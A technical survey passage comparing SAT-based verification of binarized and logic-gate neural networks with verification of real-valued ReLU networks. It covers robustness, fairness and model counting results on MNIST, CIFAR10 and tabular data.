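Approximate counters add random parity constraints, each requiring that an odd (or even) number of bits be true in a random subset of the input bits. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. If 12 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 12 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288. With the usual settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

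Baluta and colleagues applied this method to their small dense networks, with a limit of 24 hours per formula. They counted the solutions to 97.1% of 1,056 formulas, including some about fairness and hidden backdoors. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 came from the largest architecture.

In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues used the same kind of counter on their sparse networks with a limit of only 600 seconds. They report that, for images with at least one attack at ε = 5 grey levels, 80% of counts finished on average, but the results for their 12 networks range from 70% to 100% and average about 90%. On MNIST, adding the L1 penalty to ternary training made the formulas much shorter and raised the share of finished counts from 71% to 100%.

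Narodytska and colleagues present this as scaling to larger networks. Their architecture is larger, but after training their sparse networks had only 20,000 to 41,000 non-zero weights, fewer than the largest dense network in the earlier study. The earlier study had a 24-hour limit, and Baluta and colleagues counted 93.2% of their formulas within 12 hours, although Narodytska and colleagues write that the method took 24 hours and left many queries unsolved. The two studies also used different images and allowed different changes, so the ratio of their time limits does not measure the effect of sparsity.

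For images with at least one attack, the counts show that the networks misclassified an average of 16% to 17% of the allowed inputs for digits with photographic backgrounds, and 4% to 7% for plain digits and clothing. Sparsity and stabilization changed these shares little.

Yang and colleagues built a counter on top of CryptoMiniSat-BNN and ran it on the 960 dense-network queries with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Without certificates, it completed 868 counts, compared with 816 for an approximate counter that uses inequalities and 770 for one that uses clauses. With certificates, the new counter produced checked results for 827 queries (86%), while the clause-based counter did so for only 41 (4%). A certificate must list the values of all variables in each solution it uses, and the clause encoding adds a huge number of helper variables.

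### Two networks that must agree

SAT formulas also make it easy to verify several networks together. Jia and Rinard combined their small and large MNIST networks into an ensemble that rejects an image when the two disagree, so an attack succeeds only if both give the same wrong answer.

To write this query, they put the constraints of both networks into one formula with shared input bits. For each wrong class, a new variable is true exactly when that class has the highest score in both networks. The attack goal is that at least one of these variables is true. These are the results for ε = 0.3:

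| | Test accuracy | Attack success rate | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 94.31% | 33.58% | 0.001 s |
| Large network | 96.36% | 22.41% | 0.004 s |
| Ensemble | 93.32% | 17.21% | 0.003 s |

The ensemble's formula contains all the neurons of both networks, yet solving it took slightly less time than solving the large network's formula alone. Requiring both networks to make the same mistake probably leads to conflicts earlier in the search.

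The ensemble is harder to fool than either network, but it is less accurate on unmodified images because it rejects some that one of the networks classifies correctly. A rejection does not count as a successful attack in the query, so an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering could succeed on more than 17.21% of the images.

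## Speed and accuracy compared with real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared EEV, their combination of solver-friendly training and MiniSatCS, with exact verification of ReLU networks. They report that EEV is 338 to 2,441 times faster on the same architectures. Most of that speedup comes from setting up the problem faster. They also report "comparable verifiable accuracy in most cases", but the accuracies differ by up to 20 percentage points.

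### Eight pairs of networks

The ReLU networks are the ones Xiao and colleagues published in 2018. Jia and Rinard binarized the same small and large convolutional architectures and trained each for ε = 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and for 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR10. They used the same solving limit of 120 seconds per image. They copied the published figures for the ReLU networks rather than rerunning the networks.

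Both groups had trained their networks for easy verification. With adversarial training alone, the small ReLU network for ε = 0.1 on MNIST took an average of 651 seconds to build and 2,970 seconds to solve. With an hour per image, the verifier proved the network robust on only 19 of 100 images. Adding sparse weights, pruning and the stabilization loss cut the average build time to 5.0 seconds and the average solve time to 0.49 seconds, and the verifier then proved the network robust on 94.33% of images within two minutes each.

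These are the mean times per image, in seconds:

| Network | BNN build | BNN solve | ReLU build | ReLU solve | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1, small | 0.0158 | 0.0004 | 4.98 | 0.49 | 338 |
| MNIST 0.1, large | 0.1090 | 0.0025 | 156.74 | 0.27 | 1,408 |
| MNIST 0.3, small | 0.0140 | 0.0006 | 4.34 | 2.78 | 488 |
| MNIST 0.3, large | 0.1140 | 0.0039 | 166.39 | 37.45 | 1,729 |
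| CIFAR10 2/255, small | 0.0258 | 0.0013 | 52.58 | 13.50 | 2,441 |
| CIFAR10 2/255, large | 0.1653 | 0.0097 | 335.97 | 29.88 | 2,091 |
| CIFAR10 8/255, small | 0.0313 | 0.0014 | 38.34 | 22.33 | 1,855 |
| CIFAR10 8/255, large | 0.1691 | 0.0090 | 401.72 | 20.14 | 2,369 |

### Building and solving

A program builds a BNN formula by reading through the weights once and writing out the constraints. Building a ReLU problem takes far more work. The verifier that Xiao and colleagues used turns each image into a mixed integer program, in which every unstable ReLU needs a binary variable. It finds out which neurons are stable by solving linear programs that give the range of each neuron's sum for that image.

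Building takes between 61% and 99.8% of the total time for the ReLU networks and at least 94% for the BNNs, so the ratio of total times is mainly a ratio of build times. In the extreme case, the large MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the BNN is about 1,400 times faster in total but only 109 times faster in solving. The ReLU network's solve time of 0.27 seconds is 2.4 times the BNN's total time.

Ignoring build time would be unfair to the BNNs, however, because the linear programs solved during the ReLU verifier's build do part of the verification. Interval bounds would be much quicker to compute than the linear programs, but they would leave more neurons undecided and make the remaining problem harder to solve. EEV's build time could also shrink because, as Jia and Rinard point out, most of the formula is the same for every image and could be generated once and reused.

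Solving alone is between 109 and 15,897 times faster for the BNNs. The difference would have been larger with a longer time limit. On the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, 24.1% of the ReLU runs timed out, and these account for 29 of the 37 seconds of mean solve time. The limit applied only to solving, while building took nearly seven minutes per image for the large CIFAR10 network at 8/255.

At these speeds, checking all 10,000 CIFAR10 test images takes half an hour for the large BNN trained for 8/255 and would take 49 days for its ReLU counterpart. Xiao and colleagues checked only the first 1,000 test images for each of their large networks.

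### What the BNNs give up

| Network | BNN natural | BNN verifiable | ReLU natural | ReLU verifiable | ReLU timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1, small | 97.44% | 89.29% | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.05% |
| MNIST 0.1, large | 97.46% | 91.68% | 98.95% | 95.60% | 0% |
| MNIST 0.3, small | 94.31% | 66.42% | 97.33% | 80.68% | 1.02% |
| MNIST 0.3, large | 96.36% | 77.59% | 97.54% | 59.60% | 24.1% |
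| CIFAR10 2/255, small | 46.58% | 26.13% | 61.12% | 45.93% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR10 2/255, large | 47.35% | 30.49% | 61.41% | 41.40% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR10 8/255, small | 37.75% | 18.93% | 40.45% | 20.27% | 2.47% |
| CIFAR10 8/255, large | 35.00% | 22.55% | 42.81% | 19.80% | 5.4% |

The BNN has lower natural accuracy in all eight pairs and lower verifiable accuracy in six. The gap is largest on CIFAR10 at 2/255, where the small BNN is about 15 points behind in natural accuracy and 20 points behind in verifiable accuracy. At 8/255 the verifiable accuracies are within three points of each other, but all four are low.

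On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the gap in verifiable accuracy between the binarized and real-valued networks is only four to five points. But the small BNN leaves 10.7% of images without a proof, nearly twice the ReLU network's 5.7%.

The BNN's clearest advantage, on the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, depends on how timeouts are counted. MiniSatCS decided every image, so the BNN's true robustness on the test set is 77.59%. The ReLU network's true robustness could be anywhere between 59.6% and 83.7%, because the verifier timed out on about a quarter of the images. If those images were robust as often as the decided ones, the ReLU network's robustness would be about 78.5%, almost the same as the BNN's.

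The small ReLU network also beats the large BNN at this ε, with 80.68% verifiable and 97.33% natural accuracy. A ReLU network therefore has the highest verifiable accuracy in three of the four settings. The exception is CIFAR10 at 8/255, where the best BNN is 2.3 points ahead.

### How fair the comparison is

Xiao and colleagues ran the commercial solver Gurobi on eight Intel cores at 2.2 GHz, while Jia and Rinard used a workstation with a 24-core AMD processor. MiniSatCS is based on MiniSat, which uses only one core at a time, so faster hardware is unlikely to explain much of a speedup of hundreds or thousands of times.

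The accuracy figures are less certain. Jia and Rinard report a single run for each setting, citing limited computing resources. At 8/255, the sample of 1,000 images for the large ReLU networks adds a margin of error of about 2.5 points, nearly as large as the BNN's lead of 2.75 points.

The large ReLU networks may also have been weaker than necessary. Xiao and colleagues trained them with looser interval bounds in the stabilization loss because memory was limited. When they used the looser bounds on the small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, verifiable accuracy fell from 80.68% to 76.70%, and mean solve time rose from 2.78 to 6.43 seconds.

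The BNNs also have an advantage on MNIST because their coarse input rounding removes many small changes before the first layer. Xiao and colleagues describe no such step for their networks. A real-valued network could round its input in the same way, so any robustness gained from rounding is not a benefit of binary weights.

One of the four reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Jia and Rinard's paper, objected that the BNNs were sometimes much less accurate than real-valued networks and suggested giving up some of the speed for larger, more accurate BNNs. The published results give this idea only weak support. On CIFAR10 at 2/255, verification was 6.5 times slower for the large architecture than for the small one, and natural accuracy was only 0.8 points higher, although verifiable accuracy was 4.4 points higher. However, only the large network was trained with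 the penalty on cardinality bounds, which lowers accuracy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Another reviewer objected that all the experiments used small datasets. After reading the reply, the reviewer noted that the authors acknowledged the problem but offered no way to scale up. A third asked for comparisons with solvers that already handled cardinality constraints directly. The authors responded with more experiments, and the reviewer recommended including them in the final version.

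Two of the four reviewers answered "no" when asked whether the work was reproducible, and one of them wrote that releasing the code would be essential. Jia and Rinard released it. Yang and colleagues later tested MiniSatCS independently, but not the training method or the comparison with ReLU networks.

### Stronger real-valued networks

By 2018, certified training had already produced more robust real-valued networks than those of Xiao and colleagues, whose own paper lists the higher figures. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst error in the box. Jia and Rinard's comparison omits these results because it covers only exact verification.

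Certified training has improved a great deal since then. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* combines interval bounds with a "teacher", a second network trained with ordinary adversarial training. The new network learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unmodified images. The new network has seven layers, like the large BNN, but a different architecture.

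The table sets Jia and Rinard's most robust BNN at each ε beside real-valued networks. It gives verifiable accuracy, with the natural accuracy of the same network in brackets:

| Setting | BNN, 2020 | ReLU, exact verification, 2018 | Certified training, 2018 | Certified ReLU training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 93.71% (96.36%) | 95.60% (98.95%) | 96.60% (99.00%) | 98.53% (99.25%) |
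| MNIST 0.3 | 77.59% (96.36%) | 80.68% (97.33%) | 82.00% (96.60%) | 93.98% (98.85%) |
| CIFAR10 2/255 | 32.18% (37.75%) | 45.93% (61.12%) | 53.89% (68.28%) | 65.08% (79.21%) |
| CIFAR10 8/255 | 22.55% (35.00%) | 20.27% (40.45%) | 35.20% (54.20%) | 35.84% (53.69%) |

(The BNNs for MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR10 at 2/255 are ones trained for the larger ε, 0.3 and 8/255. The 2018 certified result for 8/255 used a slightly smaller ε, 7.65/255. That result and the two for MNIST come from only 500 test images.)

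The best BNN is now 5 to 33 points behind real-valued networks in verifiable accuracy. Most of this gap remains even when the real-valued networks are not trained with the newest method. With plain interval bound propagation, retuned in a shared software library, they reach 93.80% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 55.99% on CIFAR10 at ε = 2/255.

Verification also leaves few images undecided for networks trained this way. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tested its networks with AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, and with the verifier α,β-CROWN. The share of images that withstood the attacks was at most 3.3 percentage points above the share proved robust. Verifying a BNN gives an answer for every image, but doing the same for these ReLU networks would settle only a few more cases.

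Training matters as much for ReLU networks as it does for BNNs. The teachers reached at least 99.4% natural accuracy on MNIST and withstood most attacks. But α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove any of the teachers robust on any of the first ten images.

### Verification times in 2026

The accuracy figures for certified training come without verification times, so it is harder to tell how much of EEV's speed advantage remains. The closest match comes from Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*. They ran α,β-CROWN on MNIST networks with the same layer sizes as the small BNN, using 300 test images. The table shows their results for a training method called CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones:

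| Small MNIST network | Natural accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, ε = 0.1 | 97.44% | 89.29% | 0.016 s |
| ReLU, α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.1 | 97.67% | 93.67% | about 40 s |
| BNN, ε = 0.3 | 94.31% | 66.42% | 0.015 s |
| ReLU, α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.3 | 97.67% | 83.33% | about 40 s |

The 40-second average over all the MNIST experiments would still make the BNN more than 2,000 times faster, but it is longer than the 5 to 7 seconds that Xiao and colleagues needed in 2018. Maleki and colleagues used an old graphics card with 12 GB of memory and were proposing a rival verifier, so they had less reason to tune α,β-CROWN for speed. They also report identical natural accuracies at both values of ε for all four training methods, which would be a surprising coincidence for separately trained networks.

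On CIFAR10, α,β-CROWN took about 120 seconds per image. A ReLU network with five convolutional layers had 54.00% natural and 39.50% verifiable accuracy at ε = 2/255, measured on 200 images. The large BNN took 0.175 seconds per image at the same ε and had 47.35% natural and 30.49% verifiable accuracy.

The BNNs remained easy to verify at larger perturbations than they had been trained for. Jia and Rinard's small BNN, trained for ε = 0.1, had a verifiable accuracy of 66.49% at ε = 0.2, and the solver took 0.002 seconds on average and never timed out. The coarse input rounding probably helped. By contrast, when Maleki and colleagues tested two networks trained for ε = 0.1 at ε = 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. Their own method finished but proved at most 8% of images robust, and PGD accuracy was only 32% to 34%.

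Training methods have also made ReLU networks faster to verify, but by much smaller factors than EEV's advantage. Liu and colleagues report that their consistency training speeds up verification by up to 450%.

Complete verification of the most accurate ReLU networks still requires powerful hardware, whereas MiniSatCS needs no graphics processor. The experiments in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 graphics processors and 2 TB of memory in each machine for every dataset except MNIST.

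### Proofs without a search

A user who does not need an answer for every image can avoid complete verification. If a network was trained with interval bounds, computing those bounds once may prove that its prediction for an image is robust, and this takes only a little longer than running the network.

Lipschitz networks allow another quick test because their design limits how much the scores can change when the input changes. In a 1-Lipschitz network, for example, changing every pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε. If the correct class leads all the others by more than 2ε, no such change can alter the answer.

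One such network, SortNet, has 40.39% verifiable and 54.84% natural accuracy on CIFAR10 at 8/255, compared with 22.55% and 35.00% for the best BNN. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in this setting. EEV's speedup over complete ReLU verifiers therefore doesn't indicate how its speed compares with that of these simpler tests.

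Exact verification still has the advantage of returning a counterexample when the property fails, and it can handle questions other than robustness. Jia and Rinard argue that their query about two networks giving the same wrong answer would be hard to formulate efficiently for real-valued networks. A reviewer doubted this and pointed to earlier work that combined several linear conditions with "and" and "or".

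BNNs also avoid most rounding errors, but this advantage has narrowed. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the third-placed tool, PyRAT, computes bounds that remain valid under floating-point rounding, but the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

### Larger images

Verification of real-valued networks has moved well beyond CIFAR10. The 2025 competition included residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. The tools had 100 seconds per image. The team that proposed these benchmarks removed images that simple bounds could already verify, so competition times would overstate the time needed for a typical image.

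Certified training also works on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 pixel colour images, though with modest accuracy. Adversarial distillation reached 40.06% natural and 28.19% verifiable accuracy at ε = 1/255.

The main evidence for BNNs on larger images comes from the traffic-sign benchmark, where no tool has proved robustness for any image. The benchmark's networks were dense and trained only for accuracy, so the result does not show that EEV's training would fail on such images. Jia and Rinard did not test this training beyond CIFAR10, where all four of their robustly trained BNNs classified fewer than half of the unmodified test images correctly.

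## Networks with few inputs per neuron by design

Sparse training lowers the average fan-in, but it can still leave a few neurons with a hundred inputs or more. An architecture that limits every unit to a few input bits prevents this. One can then list a unit's output for every possible input and write out its logic without a counter.

### Patterns that let neurons share work

In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues proposed two ways to help the neurons in a layer share partial sums. They tested neither, because their experiments covered only changes to single neurons.

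One proposal gives all non-zero weights of a neuron the same sign, so that neurons can share counts of their inputs. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when at least 2 of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and another when at least 2 of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are true. The second condition means that at most 1 of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true, so both neurons can use one count of x₁, x₂ and x₃. That count would not help if the second neuron's inputs were x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃. Sharing also requires the neurons to have their zeros in similar places, so Narodytska and colleagues thought a predefined pattern of zeros was more promising.

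One such pattern is the butterfly matrix, which replaces a dense matrix with a product of very sparse ones. For eight inputs, the standard form has three matrices with two non-zero entries per row. The first combines neighbouring values, the second values two places apart, and the third values four places apart, so every output still depends on all eight inputs. For 1,024 inputs, ten such matrices have 20,480 non-zero entries, compared with about a million in the dense matrix.

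Narodytska and colleagues left open whether butterfly matrices work with one-bit weights. If a sign function followed each sparse matrix, the layer would become a small network of two-input neurons. Other researchers have since built networks from units with about that many inputs, though not from butterfly matrices.

### Filters as truth tables

*A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2022) introduced Truth Table nets, convolutional networks whose filters each read at most 16 bits and output one bit. The weights inside a filter can be real numbers. After training, a program runs each filter on every possible input, stores the outputs in a truth table and discards the weights. A 16-bit filter needs a table with 65,536 rows, whereas a neuron with 784 binary inputs would need about 10²³⁶.

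Their example is a filter with four input bits and the weights 10, −1, 3 and −5, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum is positive. When x₀ is 1, the sum is at least 4, so the output is always 1. These are the other eight rows:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum for x₀ = 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
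| 1 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

(The paper leaves out the −1 in three of these sums, which changes no output.)

The filter therefore computes x₀ ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₃). The input x₁ has a non-zero weight but never affects the result, so it drops out. With output y, the filter takes four clauses:

- (¬x₀ ∨ y), (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ y)
- (x₀ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬y), (x₀ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬y)

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method, finds the shortest formula for filters of up to 12 bits. For 13 to 16 bits, Benamira and colleagues use a compact formula that may not be the shortest.

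Knowledge about the data can shorten the formula further. If x₂ means "born in the US" and x₃ means "born in France", they cannot both be true, so the simplifier can assign either output to the truth-table rows where both are true. The example then shrinks to x₀ ∨ x₂. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, this reduced one network from 2,156 logic gates to 1,475 without lowering its accuracy. A proof about the shorter formula covers only inputs that satisfy the assumptions used to shorten it.

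The example filter is a single weighted sum, but the filters in the actual networks have two layers of weights with a non-linear function between them, so they can compute functions that a single weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute, such as "exactly one of two bits is true".

Small filters limit which inputs can be combined. A filter that covers five positions in four channels would have 20 input bits and need a table of more than a million rows. Splitting the channels into two groups reduces this to 10 bits and 1,024 rows per filter, but then no filter combines bits from both groups. The final layer doesn't have this size limit and still adds up many bits for each class, so comparing class scores remains a counting constraint, as in a BNN.

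### Truth Table nets beside EEV and ReLU networks

*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) verified networks with nine-bit filters and compared them with the large BNNs of Jia and Rinard, using the same input rounding and training configuration. Verification never timed out on either kind of network.

| Setting | Natural accuracy, truth tables | Natural accuracy, BNN | Verifiable accuracy, truth tables | Verifiable accuracy, BNN | Time, truth tables | Time, BNN |
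|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 98.33% | 97.46% | 95.12% | 91.68% | 0.012 s | 0.112 s |
| MNIST 0.3 | 97.43% | 96.36% | 66.24% | 77.59% | 0.065 s | 0.118 s |
| CIFAR10 2/255 | 49.23% | 47.35% | 32.32% | 30.49% | 0.060 s | 0.175 s |
| CIFAR10 8/255 | 31.13% | 35.00% | 21.08% | 22.55% | 0.040 s | 0.178 s |

At the smaller ε, the Truth Table nets have higher accuracy of both kinds. At the larger ε, their verifiable accuracy is lower. Benamira and colleagues call this loss slight, although it is 11 points on MNIST, and suggest training designed for robustness as a remedy.

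The Truth Table net's speed advantage depends on which BNN it is compared with. Jia and Rinard's small BNN for MNIST at ε = 0.3 has a verifiable accuracy of 66.42%, almost the same as the Truth Table net's, and takes 0.015 seconds per image, less than a quarter of the Truth Table net's time. The small BNNs are also faster in both CIFAR10 settings. But Benamira and colleagues used a laptop processor and Jia and Rinard used a workstation, so differences of this size do not show which formulas are easier to solve.

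The choice of SAT solver seems to matter less for Truth Table nets than for BNNs. Benamira and colleagues tried nine solvers on the MNIST network for ε = 0.3. The fastest, MiniCard, took 0.0008 seconds and the slowest took 0.0033 seconds. On the corresponding large BNN, MiniSat was about 50 times slower than MiniSatCS. MiniCard handles counting constraints directly, which should help with the final layer. If 0.0008 seconds is typical, solving takes only about 1% of the 0.065 seconds per image, and building the formula probably takes most of the rest.

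The comparison with ReLU networks shows much larger factors:

| Dataset | α,β-CROWN on ReLU networks | Timeouts | Truth Table nets | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96 s | 13% | 0.06 s | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 175 s | 27% | 0.14 s | 0% |

These averages come from seven benchmarks of the 2021 verification competition. The two columns describe different networks, and Benamira and colleagues say that a direct comparison is not possible. The baseline is also old, as Ladner and colleagues describe the fifth competition since 2021.

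Larger filters make Truth Table nets more accurate. On CIFAR10, increasing the filters' input from 4 to 16 bits raised accuracy from 77.5% to 86.0%, but each table grew from 16 rows to 65,536. These networks start with a real-valued convolution, unlike the verified ones. Without that layer, the best CIFAR10 result was 70.75%, with 12-bit filters and 189 million logic gates. The verified networks are even less accurate, partly because they use smaller filters and are trained for robustness.

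### Logic gate networks

Logic gate networks reduce the fan-in to two. Two bits have four combinations, so a gate can compute one of only 2⁴ = 16 functions, such as "and", "or", "exactly one" or "copy the first input". In the original 2022 version, the wiring is random and fixed before training, and training chooses each gate's function.

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) explains how gradient descent can choose each gate's function. Training treats the bits as probabilities, so "a and b" becomes ab, and "exactly one of a and b" becomes a + b − 2ab. Each gate also has 16 adjustable numbers, one for each possible function of two bits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The gate outputs the average of the 16 functions' results, weighted by these probabilities. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, "and" gives 0.18 and "exactly one" gives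 0.74, so a gate that is 25% "and" and 75% "exactly one" outputs 0.60. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable function.

A gate needs at most four clauses, one for each row of its truth table. Networks with random wiring can have trouble with images because they cannot exploit the relationships between neighbouring pixels. They reached only 62% accuracy on CIFAR10. Petersen and colleagues therefore arranged gates in small trees and applied each tree across the whole image, like a convolutional filter. They also started each gate with a 90% probability of copying its first input, which keeps signals from fading in deep networks. These changes raised accuracy to 86.29%, with 61 million gates.

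A formula for that network could have up to 244 million clauses, though gates that only copy an input need none. This upper limit is higher than the estimate for the dense BNNs that ran out of memory in 2020. An accurate network can still be large even though a small fan-in makes each gate simple.

### Global robustness and fairness

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, wrote a SAT encoding for properties that cover all inputs, such as global robustness. The usual robustness query covers only a box around one test image. Global robustness requires the network to give the same class to any two inputs that lie close together.

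Without a further condition, only a constant classifier could pass, because if you change an input of one class into an input of another in small steps, the answer must flip at some step. Kresse and colleagues therefore require agreement only when the network is confident about x. Each class has its own group of output bits, and the class with the most true bits wins. The confidence is the winner's share of all true bits, so 30 true bits for one class and 10 for the other give 75%.

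The encoding contains two copies of the network, one for x and one for y, plus the distance limit, the confidence condition and the requirement that the two predictions differ. A satisfying assignment is a pair of inputs that violates the property. For fairness, x and y must be identical except for a protected attribute such as group membership.

The tests used the solver Kissat and five tabular datasets with 7 to 16 features. The smallest, German Credit, has 1,000 records, and the largest, a five-class version of Adult, has 195,665. All networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. In a May 2026 talk, *Weightless Networks for Verification and Control*, co-author Lampert described the networks' accuracy as "decent" on simple benchmarks and said that SAT solving works if they are "reasonably small".

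These networks are very small compared with the image classifiers. Two copies of the largest one have 1,800 gates and at most 7,200 clauses, not counting the conditions on distance, confidence and class scores. With three layers of two-input gates, each output bit depends on at most eight input bits, so a table of 256 rows can describe it. The task is difficult mainly because it combines many such bits into class scores and searches over all pairs of inputs. Its solve time is not comparable with EEV's time for one image, because the network is much smaller and the question much broader.

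### Work in 2026

Most recent research on logic gate networks aims to make them more accurate. Some versions, including the one that *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) builds on, learn the wiring as well as the gates. This does not make the formula longer if each gate still has two inputs. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) also train units with more than two inputs, whose tables double in size with each added input.

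Making logic gate networks bigger has improved accuracy less than it does for conventional networks. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that accuracy levels off as they add more gate trees, because many trees learn similar functions. Letting the network choose a group of gates for each image raised CIFAR10 accuracy from 68.56% to 70.28%, but adding layers did not help. They acknowledge that logic gate networks remain less accurate than conventional ones. They did not verify any of their networks.

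Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2026) also report that depth lowers accuracy in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. They attribute this to the way training represents each gate and propose a more compact representation. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead gives every gate direct access to the original input. This could also help a solver, because each output can depend on fewer input bits. If each gate reads one bit from the previous layer and one from the input, an output after ten layers depends on at most 11 input bits, compared with up to 1,024 under ordinary wiring.

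Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, trained networks of small lookup tables to control simulated robots. According to Lampert's talk, these networks matched real-valued networks on four of five tasks, but on the fifth their typical score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for the real-valued ones. Lampert lists controllers with provable guarantees as future work.

### Fixed or learned fan-in

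| | Sparse BNN | Truth Table net | Logic gate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | Layer sizes, counting neurons | Which few bits each filter reads | Two inputs per gate, usually also the wiring |
| Learned | Which connections exist, their signs and the bounds | Almost any function of those bits | One of 16 functions per gate |
| Verified property | Robustness around single images | Robustness around single images | Global robustness and fairness |
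| Data in those tests | MNIST, CIFAR10 | MNIST, CIFAR10 | Tables with 7 to 16 features |

A fixed fan-in guarantees short constraints without a sparsity penalty to tune. Trained sparsity can find connections that a designer would not have chosen, and the resulting fan-in is sometimes similar. In Jia and Rinard's small MNIST network, BinMask left about 1.4 inputs per filter in the first layer and 26 in the second, compared with nine in the verified Truth Table nets.

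Limiting each neuron to a few inputs does not necessarily reduce accuracy on CIFAR10. Without robust training, the large BinMask network reached 67.46%, the best Truth Table net without a real-valued first layer reached 70.75%, and the convolutional logic gate network reached 86.29%. But the last two need 189 million and 61 million gates, respectively, and neither paper reports a verification time for them.
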